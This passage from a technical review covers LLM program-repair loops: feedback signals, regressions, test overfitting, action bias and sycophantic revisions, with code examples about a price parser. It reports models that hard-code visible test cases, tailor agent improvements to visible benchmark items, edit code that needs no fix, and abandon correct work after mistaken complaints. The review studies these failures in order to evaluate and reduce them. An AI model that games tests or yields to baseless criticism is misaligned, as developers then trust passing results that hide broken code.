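| Minimal: a statement that the code is wrong | 53.1% | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% |
| Compiler: warnings from a code checker | 49.2% | 81.4% | 31.2% | 34.9% |
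| Skilled: advice from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% |

The two highest scores depend on expert advice from a model that had seen the answer, and a real repair loop would not have that advice. The scores show how much a correct diagnosis helps, but not that a loop should combine every available signal. On the SWE-bench bugs, the expert advice worked slightly better alone than with the other signals.

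Giving the models test results raised scores by only 4.8 points over telling them only that the code was wrong. The prompt described the intended behaviour, so the models could apparently find many faults by comparing the code with that description. The advantage of test results grew over further rounds, because each round produced a new test report while the minimal message stayed the same. On CoderEval, the gap widened from about 5 points after one round to about 9 after three.

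Compiler feedback did worse than the bare statement, by almost 9 points on the SWE-bench bugs. Despite its name, this feedback came from tools such as pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style without running it. Its warnings may be accurate but unrelated to the failure. In one example, one function passed an extra argument to another. When given the test's stack trace, which identified the mismatch, the model removed the extra argument. When given pylint's warnings about unused arguments, it tidied those and left the bug in place. When given advice from a model that had not seen the solution, it wrote a much longer revision that added error handling but kept the bug.

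These scores measure whether the function passed, so they don't distinguish failed repairs from regressions. The same tests provided the feedback and the final scores, so the comparison can't detect overfitting to those tests.

### Revisions that miss the point or break something else

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) tested more recent models and examined how they used feedback. Each model had up to five attempts at a task and received feedback after every failure. In binary mode, the feedback for code was "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." In raw mode, the model saw up to two failed tests with the call, the expected output and the actual output. In critic mode, used for non-coding tasks, a language model wrote a critique.

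The table gives the share of 40 tasks from HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, that each model solved within five attempts.

| Model | Independent attempts | Binary feedback | Test details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Sonnet gained 26 points from a message that carries at most one bit of information. This is consistent with Adnan and Kuhn's calculation, because most of the guidance can come from the model's own knowledge once it has a reason to look again. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* likewise found that telling agents "that's wrong" once after a failed request, then giving them one repair round, raised the completion of request chains from 51% to 59%. The agents needed the outside verdict because their own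 judgements of whether an implementation was correct were right only 53% of the time.

Some of the gain from test details may come from overfitting to the tests. The feedback includes expected outputs from the tests that grade the next attempt, although it also includes an instruction not to hard-code them.

For critiques, what the critic knew mattered most. On a set of expert reasoning tasks, revisions fixed 74% of the requirements that the first attempt had failed when the critiques came from a model that knew the grading criteria. When the critiques were written without the criteria, revisions fixed 37%, the same as independent attempts. The expert and skilled advice in *FeedbackEval* differed in the same way.

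On the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the attempt that had just failed. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code. In one task, the tests called a function, `any_account_below_zero`, whose name the prompt had left out by mistake. The feedback contained the failed call, and Sonnet renamed its function and passed. Qwen resubmitted its code twice, noted the mismatch in its fourth answer but kept the old name, and then returned to its original code.

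To classify less obvious cases, Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions across coding and other tasks. It labelled 22% as addressing none of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 44% as addressing all of it. A second model agreed with 80% of the labels it checked.

Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. In one task, GPT-5.2 reviewed material for a podcast under 18 requirements and failed four of them. Its next attempts failed three, then two, then one. The fifth attempt fixed the remaining problem but broke a requirement that the previous two attempts had met, so the task ended in failure.

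Breakages of this kind were common in tasks with long lists of requirements and less common in the coding tasks, but the coding tasks involved short functions with little existing behaviour to damage. A repository with dozens of pass-to-pass tests per task is more like the podcast review, and its failure reports don't list what must stay the same either.

### Reports of bugs that are already fixed

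The reports discussed so far were incomplete but true. A user's bug report can also be out of date, for instance because another developer has already fixed the problem. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the developer's fix already applied. The agent received the original bug report, and the correct response was to leave the program unchanged, although it could edit tests, comments and documentation without penalty.

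Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, made unnecessary changes to the program in 35–65% of cases, even though the software was ready to run and the fix was the latest entry in the project's change history. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and had the agents install the software themselves, Sonnet left the code alone in 50% of cases, down from 65%.

They compared four sets of instructions on two of the models. They also tested two of the four on 150 tasks that started instead from a weaker model's incomplete fix. The table shows how often the agent left the program unchanged, which is right if the code was already fixed and wrong if it was only partly fixed.

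| Instructions | Fixed: Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed: GPT-5.4 mini | Partly fixed: Sonnet 4.6 | Partly fixed: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

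Asking the agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. Sonnet found that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs under each of the last two instructions, but it left the code alone much more often when the instructions allowed it to make no change. Gloaguen and colleagues call this tendency to edit code that needs no fix an action bias. They suggest that it comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a patch, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

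Allowing agents to do nothing also made them more likely to skip code that still needed a repair. With only the bug report and no such permission, Sonnet already edited just 29% of the programs that were still wrong, compared with 35% of those that were correct. The partly fixed tasks were harder than average, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Sonnet's decision to edit seems to have had little to do with whether the code needed it.

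An unnecessary edit is not always a regression. In 47% of the Sonnet runs with unnecessary edits, the agent made at least one change that had no real effect on behaviour. But in 87% of them, it changed code unrelated to the reported bug, and each such change risks breaking something for no benefit.

Checking the change history or trying to reproduce the bug before editing takes little effort and may also help prevent unnecessary edits. Sonnet looked at the change history in 64% of the runs in which it correctly left the code alone, compared with 31% of the runs in which it made unnecessary edits. It tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49% and 30% of those runs, respectively.

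### Complaints about code that works

A person reviewing an agent's work can be mistaken. In an example from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), an agent's code passes all 153 tests, but the user says it is wrong without naming a failing case. The agent then rewrites the code and breaks three tests.

Bui measured this effect by asking five Gemini models to judge whether a patch met each of its requirements, before and after a complaint of this kind. The complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement. That is a poor response to a message that gives no information about where the fault might be. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement was met.

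Bui's remedy is for the agent to write a private checklist before it reads the user's reply. Each entry contains a claim about the work, the agent's confidence in it from 0 to 1, and the evidence, such as a passing test or a note that nobody has checked the claim. In the price module, one entry might claim that malformed lines are still skipped, with a confidence of 0.9 and the name of a test that covers them.

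The agent then matches the reply to the claims it concerns. If its confidence in a claim is at least 0.5, its response depends on how specific the complaint is. If the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it checks that case and changes the code only if the check finds an error. If its confidence is below 0.5, it fixes the part the user identified, or asks a question if the complaint could refer to several low-confidence claims.

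With the checklist, the models reversed only 1 of 6,130 correct judgements. In a separate test on finished reports and calculations, mistaken criticism led the models to spoil 55% of the correct ones. This fell to 12% when they wrote the checklist before reading the criticism, but only to 45% when they wrote it afterwards. A model that has already read a criticism tends to describe the evidence in a way that agrees with it.

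Results were less consistent when the models wrote code over several turns with a simulated user who made mistaken complaints.

| Gemini model | Complaints followed by an edit: standard | With checklist | Tasks passed: standard | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 54% | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 3.5 Flash | 56% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 3.6 Flash | 75% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 3.8 Flash | 80% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
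| 4.0 Argon | 58% | 23% | 30% | 35% |

In the main results, which leave out Flash-Lite, the checklist reduced how often models made unnecessary edits after mistaken complaints, from 56–80% to 23–50%. But only the two newest models passed more tasks with it. Bui suggests that on smaller models, writing down claims before any tests have run can commit the agent to an unfinished draft. The samples were small, with 20 tasks for 3.8 Flash. Few of the unnecessary edits did any harm. In the standard setting, 4.0 Argon edited after 22 of 38 mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement after only 3.

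Telling the agent to stand firm unless the user provides new evidence is simpler than using the checklist, but the agent must then decide what counts as new evidence after reading the complaint, and it is equally firm about parts it has tested and parts it has not. When the simulated user reported mostly real bugs in unfinished code, 3.5 Flash made no edit after 6 of 11 valid reports with this instruction, but tried to fix all 11 with the checklist.

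The checklist did not always avoid the same problem. In another test, 3.8 Flash submitted a finished patch, a reviewer challenged one requirement, and a hidden test determined whether the reviewer was right. The model made no edit after 10 of 26 valid complaints with the checklist and 9 of 26 with the instruction to stand firm, compared with 4 of 24 with neither. It still ended with more correct patches with the checklist (14 of 53) than in the standard setting (7 of 52). When asked to review its own work without a checklist, it ended with 13 of 52 correct, so much of the gain may have come from a second look at the patch.

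## Patches that pass the reported tests and fail others

Even an accurate failure report covers only the inputs that someone thought to test. Many programs give the right output on those inputs and the wrong output on others. For example, this version of `parse_price` passes all ten tests of the price module:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text == "1,200":
        return 1200.0
    return float(text)
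```

A hidden test with the price "3,450" would fail, so the patch overfits the visible test. The patch causes no regression, because every price that worked before still works. The earlier repair that returned 0.0 for malformed prices also passes all ten tests, but it makes the average wrong. Test overfitting therefore includes both unfinished repairs and regressions, and a single overfitting rate usually counts them together.

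### Why a loop collects false successes

A repair loop that edits until the tests pass keeps whichever program passes first, whether or not it is correct. Let *c* be the share of a model's candidate patches that are correct, and *f* the share of its incorrect patches that pass the visible tests anyway. If correct patches always pass, the share of passing patches that are wrong is

*w* = (1 − *c*)*f* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

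Suppose that 10% of incorrect patches pass the tests. On an easy task, where half of the candidates are correct, about 9% of the passing patches are wrong. On a hard task, where only 5% of the candidates are correct, about 66% of the passing patches are wrong, even though the tests are just as strong. The later rounds of a repair loop are spent on tasks that the model failed at first, which tend to be the hard ones, so patches that pass in those rounds deserve less trust than patches that pass early.

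*Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that in two older repair systems, SPR and Prophet, incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting these systems search a wider range of patches could reduce the number of correct repairs, because they found more of these incorrect patches along the way.

Research on test overfitting in program repair goes back to 2015, when Smith, Barr and colleagues published *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They ran two repair tools that did not use language models on small student programs, then judged the patches with a second, independent set of tests. The median patch passed every test that had guided the repair but only 75% of the independent tests. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break behaviour as to fix it.

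### Refining a patch against a generated test

Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, asked the same question about language models, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the repair system Agentless wrote an initial patch, and a separate system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the user's bug report. Both systems used either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The repair loop could run the generated test but not the benchmark's hidden tests.

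A patch passed this first stage if the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the new code. Of the 229 patches that passed with Claude, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. Of the 176 that passed with GPT-4o, 58 (33.0%) failed them.

The remaining patches went through a refinement loop of up to 15 rounds:

1. The loop runs the test on the old and new code. It gives the logs, the changed functions and the test to a critic, which is also a language model.
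2. The critic chooses whether to change the code or the test, and names a suspect line, the relevant line of the bug report and any other function worth reading.
3. The model rewrites the part that the critic chose.
4. If the test still does not fail before the patch and pass after it, the loop scores the new pair of patch and test, and keeps it only if it scores higher than the previous pair.

The score is

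reward = ⅓*F* + ⅓*P* + ⅓*C*

*F* is 1 if the test fails on the old code, *P* is 1 if it passes on the new code, and each is 0 otherwise. *C* is the share of the patch's deleted and added lines that the test runs. No term depends on the repository's existing tests, so breaking other behaviour does not lower the reward.

With Claude, refinement produced a passing pair for 22 of the remaining 220 tasks. According to the paper's text, 14 of these 22 patches failed the hidden tests, although a later breakdown lists 15. By either count, most of them failed, as the calculation above would suggest for hard tasks. Refinement raised the overfitting rate from 21.8% to 25.5% (64 of 251) with Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% (71 of 198) with GPT-4o.

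Claude has seven apparent successes in the breakdown that lists 15 failures. But the initial patch had already solved one of those seven tasks, and refinement broke correct patches for two other tasks, so the net gain was four tasks.

Ahmed and Shinnar found that repair with visible tests improved results on the hidden tests on average, a better outcome than Smith and colleagues had reported for the older tools. The overfitting rate can rise even when more tasks are solved, because the rate covers only patches that pass the generated test, and refinement adds both correct and incorrect patches to that group.

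Some of the problems came from the tests. With Claude, e-Otter++ wrote a valid fail-to-pass test for only about 63% of tasks. When a test checks for the wrong behaviour, the loop should change the test, but in 18 of the 22 successful refinements it changed only the code.

In one case, a user reported that the astronomy library astropy handled quotation marks inconsistently, turning double quotes into single quotes when it processed a null string. Claude's initial patch failed the generated test. The refined patch called Python's `replace` function three times in a row, which produced the string that the test expected but didn't fix the general handling of quotes. In other cases, the models used private methods to make a test pass, which can create a security risk.

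The researchers tried to prevent this by hiding the test from the model during refinement, and then by also hiding the critic's details. The table shows how many of the patches that passed the generated test failed the hidden tests.

| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the critic's details | 15 of 22 (68%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| The critic's details only | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
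| Neither | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Hiding the test from the model did not reliably help. Fewer patches passed the test, but fewer also solved the task. The samples are too small to rank the three settings, but there is reason to expect little improvement, because the loop still runs the hidden test and stops when a patch passes, so it selects patches that pass that test.

In a further experiment, the loop received the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests, and only the pass-to-pass tests stayed hidden. Of the patches that passed the revealed tests, 5.8% with Claude (13 of 223) and 11.3% with GPT-4o (22 of 194) failed the hidden ones. These failures are regressions, whereas the earlier rates also include unfinished repairs. Much of the overfitting therefore disappears when the tests for the bug are good, but some patches still break behaviour that those tests do not cover.

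Both models are old, but newer ones also fit their work to visible cases. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then scored the results on visible and held-out cases. In 14 of 25 runs that aimed to improve an existing agent, the changes were specific to the visible cases. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and attached instructions for the categories it had seen. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

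*OWE-Bench* (2026) points out that a gap between visible and hidden scores is not enough to establish overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder. On one of its tasks, designing concrete buildings, the gap was larger for the agents' designs than for the best-known designs, but about half of the excess was related to building size. Harder cases don't explain the DeepSeek result as easily, because the score on the held-out cases fell after the change.

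### When the model writes the tests

In most real repairs, nobody supplies a failing test, so the agent writes its own from the bug report. If it misreads the report, it may make the same mistake in the patch and in the test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only with an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may patch and test the code only for non-empty lists, then conclude that the bug is gone.

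Their system gives the two jobs to separate agents. A test agent reads the report and the faulty code and writes a test without seeing any patch. The system accepts the test only if it fails cleanly on the faulty code, after which neither agent can edit it. A repair agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times using the test's output. If the patch passes, the system submits it at once. The repair agent may also submit a patch that fails, for instance because the test looks wrong. If the test agent produces no acceptable test, the system submits the first patch.

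Tao and colleagues used the same repair agent throughout, an untrained Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and changed only the source of the tests. They counted a test as successful if it was a valid fail-to-pass test. The last column is the average over three runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the tests | Successful tests | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
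| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% |

The agent scored 3.9 points lower with tests from its own model and 4.1 points higher with tests from the stronger model. A wrong patch that passes a bad test goes forward unchanged, as it would have without the test. The net loss must therefore come mainly from a higher damage rate, with the agent revising correct first patches into incorrect ones after they failed bad tests.

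Stronger models gain from their own tests, but the gain varies by benchmark. GPT-5.6-sol improved from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests would have raised the Pro score to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test is too narrow for Pro tasks, which have a median of three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one on Verified. This explanation is still a guess, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

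Incorrect patches can pass even a valid fail-to-pass test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on many alternative patches for each task. The best main configuration generated valid fail-to-pass tests for 59% of tasks, but the tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled incorrect one for only 9%.

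Many of the checks that agents run while they work don't test whether the bug is fixed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks GPT-5.6-sol ran after its first edit in 643 attempts at 110 tasks, then repeated them on the original faulty code and on the developer's fix. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about whether the bug was fixed. For example, if a program formats dates wrongly for some countries, a check that the output is a string passes both before and after the repair. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch whose only passing checks were of this kind.

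A check that also passes on the faulty code can still serve as a pass-to-pass test and catch a regression, but it is misleading when the agent treats it as proof of the repair. Xu and Wu tried telling the agent when its check had passed on the faulty code. Compared with a general reminder to consider its evidence, this reduced the share of runs that ended without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference to how many tasks the agent solved.

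Some evidence suggests that writing tests matters less than these results imply. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. When they prompted four models to write more or fewer tests, the number of tasks each model solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. *REAgent* (2026) reports that only 23–46% of its generated tests were correct on average, but that imperfect tests still improved repair.

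The results may disagree partly because the loops use tests differently. The *ExecCritic* system repeatedly returned the result of one fixed test and prompted for a revision. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied could rewrite or ignore their tests, and their test files contained more print statements than assertions. An agent that prints a value to see what the program does has less reason to change the code to match a wrong expectation.

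### What the benchmark's own tests miss

All of these studies judge patches with the benchmark's hidden tests, which are also incomplete. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, by Wang, Pradel and Liu, examined 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, written by three leading agents of the time. The researchers ran every available developer test in each repository, not just the benchmark's selection. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test of the program's behaviour that the developer's fix passed. Counting these patches as failures lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

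To check for differences that the developers' tests might miss, the researchers had GPT-4o mini compare each patch with the developer's and write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. It found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%). A patch can behave differently from the developer's and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct. For the other 51, neither the bug report nor the repository made clear what the program should do. Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed every developer test.

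Eleven of the 22 patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. One was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its `Point2D` class raises a `ValueError` if a caller creates a point with imaginary coordinates. Because of a bug, it also raised this error for ordinary coordinates when the caller had turned automatic evaluation off. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so imaginary coordinates no longer raised an error in that case either. Making `parse_price` return 0.0 for "n/a" similarly removes the price module's `ValueError`.

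If the uninspected differing patches are incorrect at the same rate as the inspected ones, about 11% of all 877 patches are wrong. This would inflate the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 points according to the body of the paper, or 6.2 according to its abstract. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate counts none of the 51 undecided cases as incorrect.

Stronger tests find more failures, but they can also fail valid patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a later project, SWE-ABS, that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger ones. Before this evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the developer's own patch, and revised or removed those tests. The original tests can also fail valid solutions because, as OpenAI's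 *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains, developers write them to check one particular change.

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, can judge aspects of a patch that no test covers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports such a review in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

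The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human patches they reviewed, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR adjusted for this strictness and still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

That half is not a regression rate, because the maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the bug, for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, as well as for breaking other code. They had no automated tests to run during the review, and the models had no chance to respond to comments, as a developer normally would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

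METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue, though the sample was small and not random. OpenAI's audit found flaws far more often, but it covered only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, where flawed tests are more likely. On an ordinary task, a failed hidden test is probably good evidence that a patch is wrong, while a full set of passes is weaker evidence that it is right.

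## How a repair breaks an interface

Some patches pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones because they change something that other code relies on. The change may be easy to see, like a renamed function, or it may leave every name and parameter as it was.

### Which breaking changes a tool can see

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes, mostly in libraries that many programs share. It separates syntactic changes, which alter the names, parameters or types in an interface, from behavioural changes, which alter only what the code does when it runs.

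A tool can list most syntactic changes by parsing and comparing the old and new versions of a file, without running either. A type checker, which compares the types of value that functions accept and return, can also find callers that no longer match the changed code. Behavioural changes usually show up only when the affected code runs. The table applies this distinction to the price module.

| What changes | Example | What can detect it |
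|---|---|---|
| Name or import path | `parse_price` becomes `parse_amount` | Parser or type checker |
| Parameters | `parse_price` also requires a currency | Parser or type checker |
| Return type | `parse_price` returns `None` for "n/a" | Type checker, if the code declares its types |
| Return value of the same type | `parse_price` returns cents instead of dollars | Running the code |
| Exceptions | `parse_price` returns 0.0 for "n/a" instead of raising `ValueError` | Running the code on malformed text |
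| Side effects and state | `load_rows` sorts the list of lines that its caller passed in | Running the code and inspecting the list afterwards |
| Order of reads from a stream | `load_rows` receives an open file, and an extra read uses up the first line | Running the code and checking every row |

The programming language affects how early an error appears. In Java, the compiler rejects a call to a method that no longer exists. But if a library's method starts returning a string instead of nothing, a program compiled against the old version fails with a "no such method" error when it runs, because Java looks up methods by their return type as well as their name. Recompiling the program usually fixes this.

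Python checks much less in advance. It reports a missing function or a wrong number of arguments only when it runs the line containing the call. It also accepts a value of any type until some code attempts an operation the value doesn't support, which may happen several functions away from the mistake.

Changing a default value can alter a program's results without causing an error. The machine learning library scikit-learn changed the default for its `gamma` setting from "auto" to "scale", which raised a model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 in an example the review cites. A parser can detect the changed default, but the code has to be run to find the effect on the results.

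Behavioural changes can outnumber syntactic ones. In one reviewed study of 1,519 breaking changes in JavaScript packages, 68.1% were behavioural. In another study, of 296 behavioural changes in Java libraries, 54.7% involved return values, 35.5% exceptions, and 9.8% side effects or internal state. About 36% of the 296 needed more than a simple assertion to detect, for example because they affected an object's internal state. These harder-to-detect changes caused 60 of the 112 real bugs (54%) that the study traced to behavioural changes.

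These figures come from library releases, so they don't measure the mix of breaking changes that models make during repair. But they suggest that a check limited to names and parameters would miss a large share of breaking changes.

### A bad repair of `parse_price`

The failure report for the comma test ends with a `ValueError` for the text "1,200". A model could infer two problems from this line: `float` does not accept the comma, and the function raises an error. The following repair addresses both.

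```python
def parse_price(text):
    try:
        return float(text.replace(",", ""))
    except ValueError:
        return None
```

The comma test now passes. But `load_rows` skips a line only when `parse_price` raises `ValueError`, so it now keeps malformed lines with a price of `None`. Two of the nine tests that used to pass add up the prices in a file with a malformed line, and both now fail. The module passes eight of its ten tests, one fewer than before the repair.

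The loop runs the tests and returns a new failure report. For one of the two tests, it looks like this:

```
FAILED test_prices.py::test_total_with_bad_line
test_prices.py:24: assert cart_total(rows) == 17.0
prices.py:19: return sum(price for name, price in rows)
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'float' and 'NoneType'
```

The only function in the stack trace is `cart_total`, which the model has not edited. `parse_price` and `load_rows` are missing because they had both returned before the error arose. The crash happens far from where the value first went wrong because Python can store `None` in a list and pass it between functions without an error, until `sum` tries to add it to a number.

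A model that works from this report is likely to edit the line it names. Counting `None` as zero removes the error:

```python
def cart_total(rows):
    return sum(price or 0 for name, price in rows)
```

All ten tests pass, so the loop stops. But the malformed line still counts as a row, which lowers the average. The table traces a file that lists a desk at 12, a lamp at "n/a" and a pen at 5.

| Version | Tests passed | Total | Average |
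|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 9 of 10 | 17.00 | 8.50 |
| `parse_price` returns `None` | 8 of 10 | `TypeError` | `TypeError` |
| `cart_total` counts `None` as zero | 10 of 10 | 17.00 | 5.67 |
| One-line fix from the start of the report | 10 of 10 | 17.00 | 8.50 |

The second edit raises the number of passing tests from eight to ten, but it makes the remaining damage harder to notice. Asking for the average stopped the program with an error after the first edit, but now returns a plausible but wrong number.

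Both failure reports were accurate but drew attention away from the cause. The first did not mention that `load_rows` relies on the `ValueError`. The second described only the current version of the program, so it did not connect the `TypeError` to the edit from the previous round. Investigating why `load_rows` had started to keep the malformed line would have led an agent back to `parse_price`.

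If the module declared that `parse_price` returns a float, a type checker would reject the first edit's `return None` before any test ran. It would still accept the earlier repair that returns 0.0, because Python's type checkers do not track which exceptions a function raises.

Developers make the same kind of mistake. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* describes a regression in a Java library that runs commands on remote machines. The method `escapeSpecialCharacters` escaped certain characters, and `containsAnySpecialChars` checked for other characters that callers had to handle themselves, typically by adding quotation marks. A developer extended `escapeSpecialCharacters` to cover the percent sign but left it in the check in `containsAnySpecialChars`, so callers escaped it a second time. Both methods kept the same names, parameters and return types.

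In 50 of the 200 regressions in that benchmark, the change broke code it had not edited. These were harder for language models to repair. Across several prompting methods that included the change responsible for the bug, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o together fixed 8 of the 50 (16%), compared with 35 of the 139 regressions (25%) in which the fault was inside the edited code.

### A guard that skips a read

Code that reads from a stream has an interface that no function signature describes. Each read advances the position in the stream, and the next read starts from there. Skipping a read can therefore corrupt every value read after it.

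GPT-4o made this mistake in RegressionBug-101, a bug in a program that decodes messages from a device and records its position. Part of each message holds the time in four bytes, followed by a status in two. Some messages ended before the status, so the program needed a guard, a condition that checks for two remaining bytes before it reads them. Rewritten in Python and simplified, the correct repair looks like this:

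```python
time = message.read(4)
if message.remaining() >= 2:
    status = message.read(2)
```

GPT-4o added six guards around four different reads. One of them covered the time:

```python
if message.remaining() >= 4:
    time = message.read(4)
if message.remaining() >= 2:
    status = message.read(2)
```

If a message breaks off three bytes into the four-byte time, the new guard skips the time but leaves those three bytes unread. They are enough to pass the next guard, which checks for a status, so the program reads the first two bytes of the time as the status and stores a wrong record. Without the new guard, trying to read four bytes from the remaining three would normally raise an error. All the tests passed because none of them used a message that ended there.

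The researchers classed this failure as over-repair, their term for over-editing. In a sample of 59 unsuccessful repairs by GPT-4o, they classified 7 (11.86%) as over-repair. The model had been given the test results and the change that introduced each bug. The percentage is a share of failures under one setup, so it doesn't measure how often a repair breaks something.

It also leaves out some similar damage, because each failure received only one label. In RegressionBug-150, a method returned a maximum instead of a minimum in two places. GPT-4o corrected one and deleted the block of code containing the other. That block ran only if a certain file existed, and the tests never created the file. The researchers filed this case under weak tests, the label for 14 of the 59 failures, although the model had also removed behaviour the program needed.

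### Finding the input that reveals the break

A test can run the right function and still miss a change in its behaviour. The message decoder's tests did not include an input that would expose the change. The price module's tests included a malformed line but checked only the total, which the bad repair left correct.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much one well-chosen input helps. In their tasks, short procedures must keep giving acceptable results after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or the database program SQLite. Some upgrades change results without causing an error. For example, one makes a program print 3 instead of `Priority.HIGH`.

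In the main experiment, repairs were chosen from code fragments the researchers had prepared, so they could run every possible repair. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. The researchers then added one input for each task, chosen because the upgrade's release note described a change that would affect it. With that input added, the check accepted 6.5% of the wrong repairs and rejected only 1.0% of the correct ones.

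These rates depend on which wrong repairs were available. When the researchers added wrong repairs designed to match the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of them still passed with the extra input. They also had models write whole programs and examined the wrong ones that ran without error on typical inputs. The extra input cut the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are imprecise, but they raise the possibility that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and that those it makes are harder to catch.

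A tester can use a release note to decide which behaviour to check. An agent that repairs a failing test rarely has one for its own edit, so it must work out from the callers which inputs matter. For `parse_price`, the `except ValueError` in `load_rows` is enough to suggest testing a malformed price, and `average_price` suggests that the test should count the rows.

### Changing one side of an interface

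An agent may have good reason to change an interface, but then it must also change the code on the other side. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 129 tasks rebuilt from real sessions with coding agents. A model attempts a task, other models assess the result and write instructions for improving it, and the first model revises its work. The paper describes two projects in which the first attempt left the two sides of an interface inconsistent.

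In one task, GLM-5.2 had to add a login service to an application written in Scala, a language whose compiler checks types. The tools for compiling the project were missing, and the model ended its first attempt without installing them. It had written a login component, but one source file was incomplete and the interfaces of several parts did not match. The attempt received full marks for readability and zero for execution.

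The revision instructions listed these defects and required a working login. This time GLM-5.2 installed the tools. It searched the project for calls to `createRoom`, found that the existing code passed two users, and changed the function to match. It also replaced some networking code and removed the library the old version had used. The compiler then reported that two other files still referred to that library, and the model updated both. Later edits introduced two more type errors, which the compiler also reported. The finished service compiled and answered login requests, and its overall score rose from 47% to 98%.

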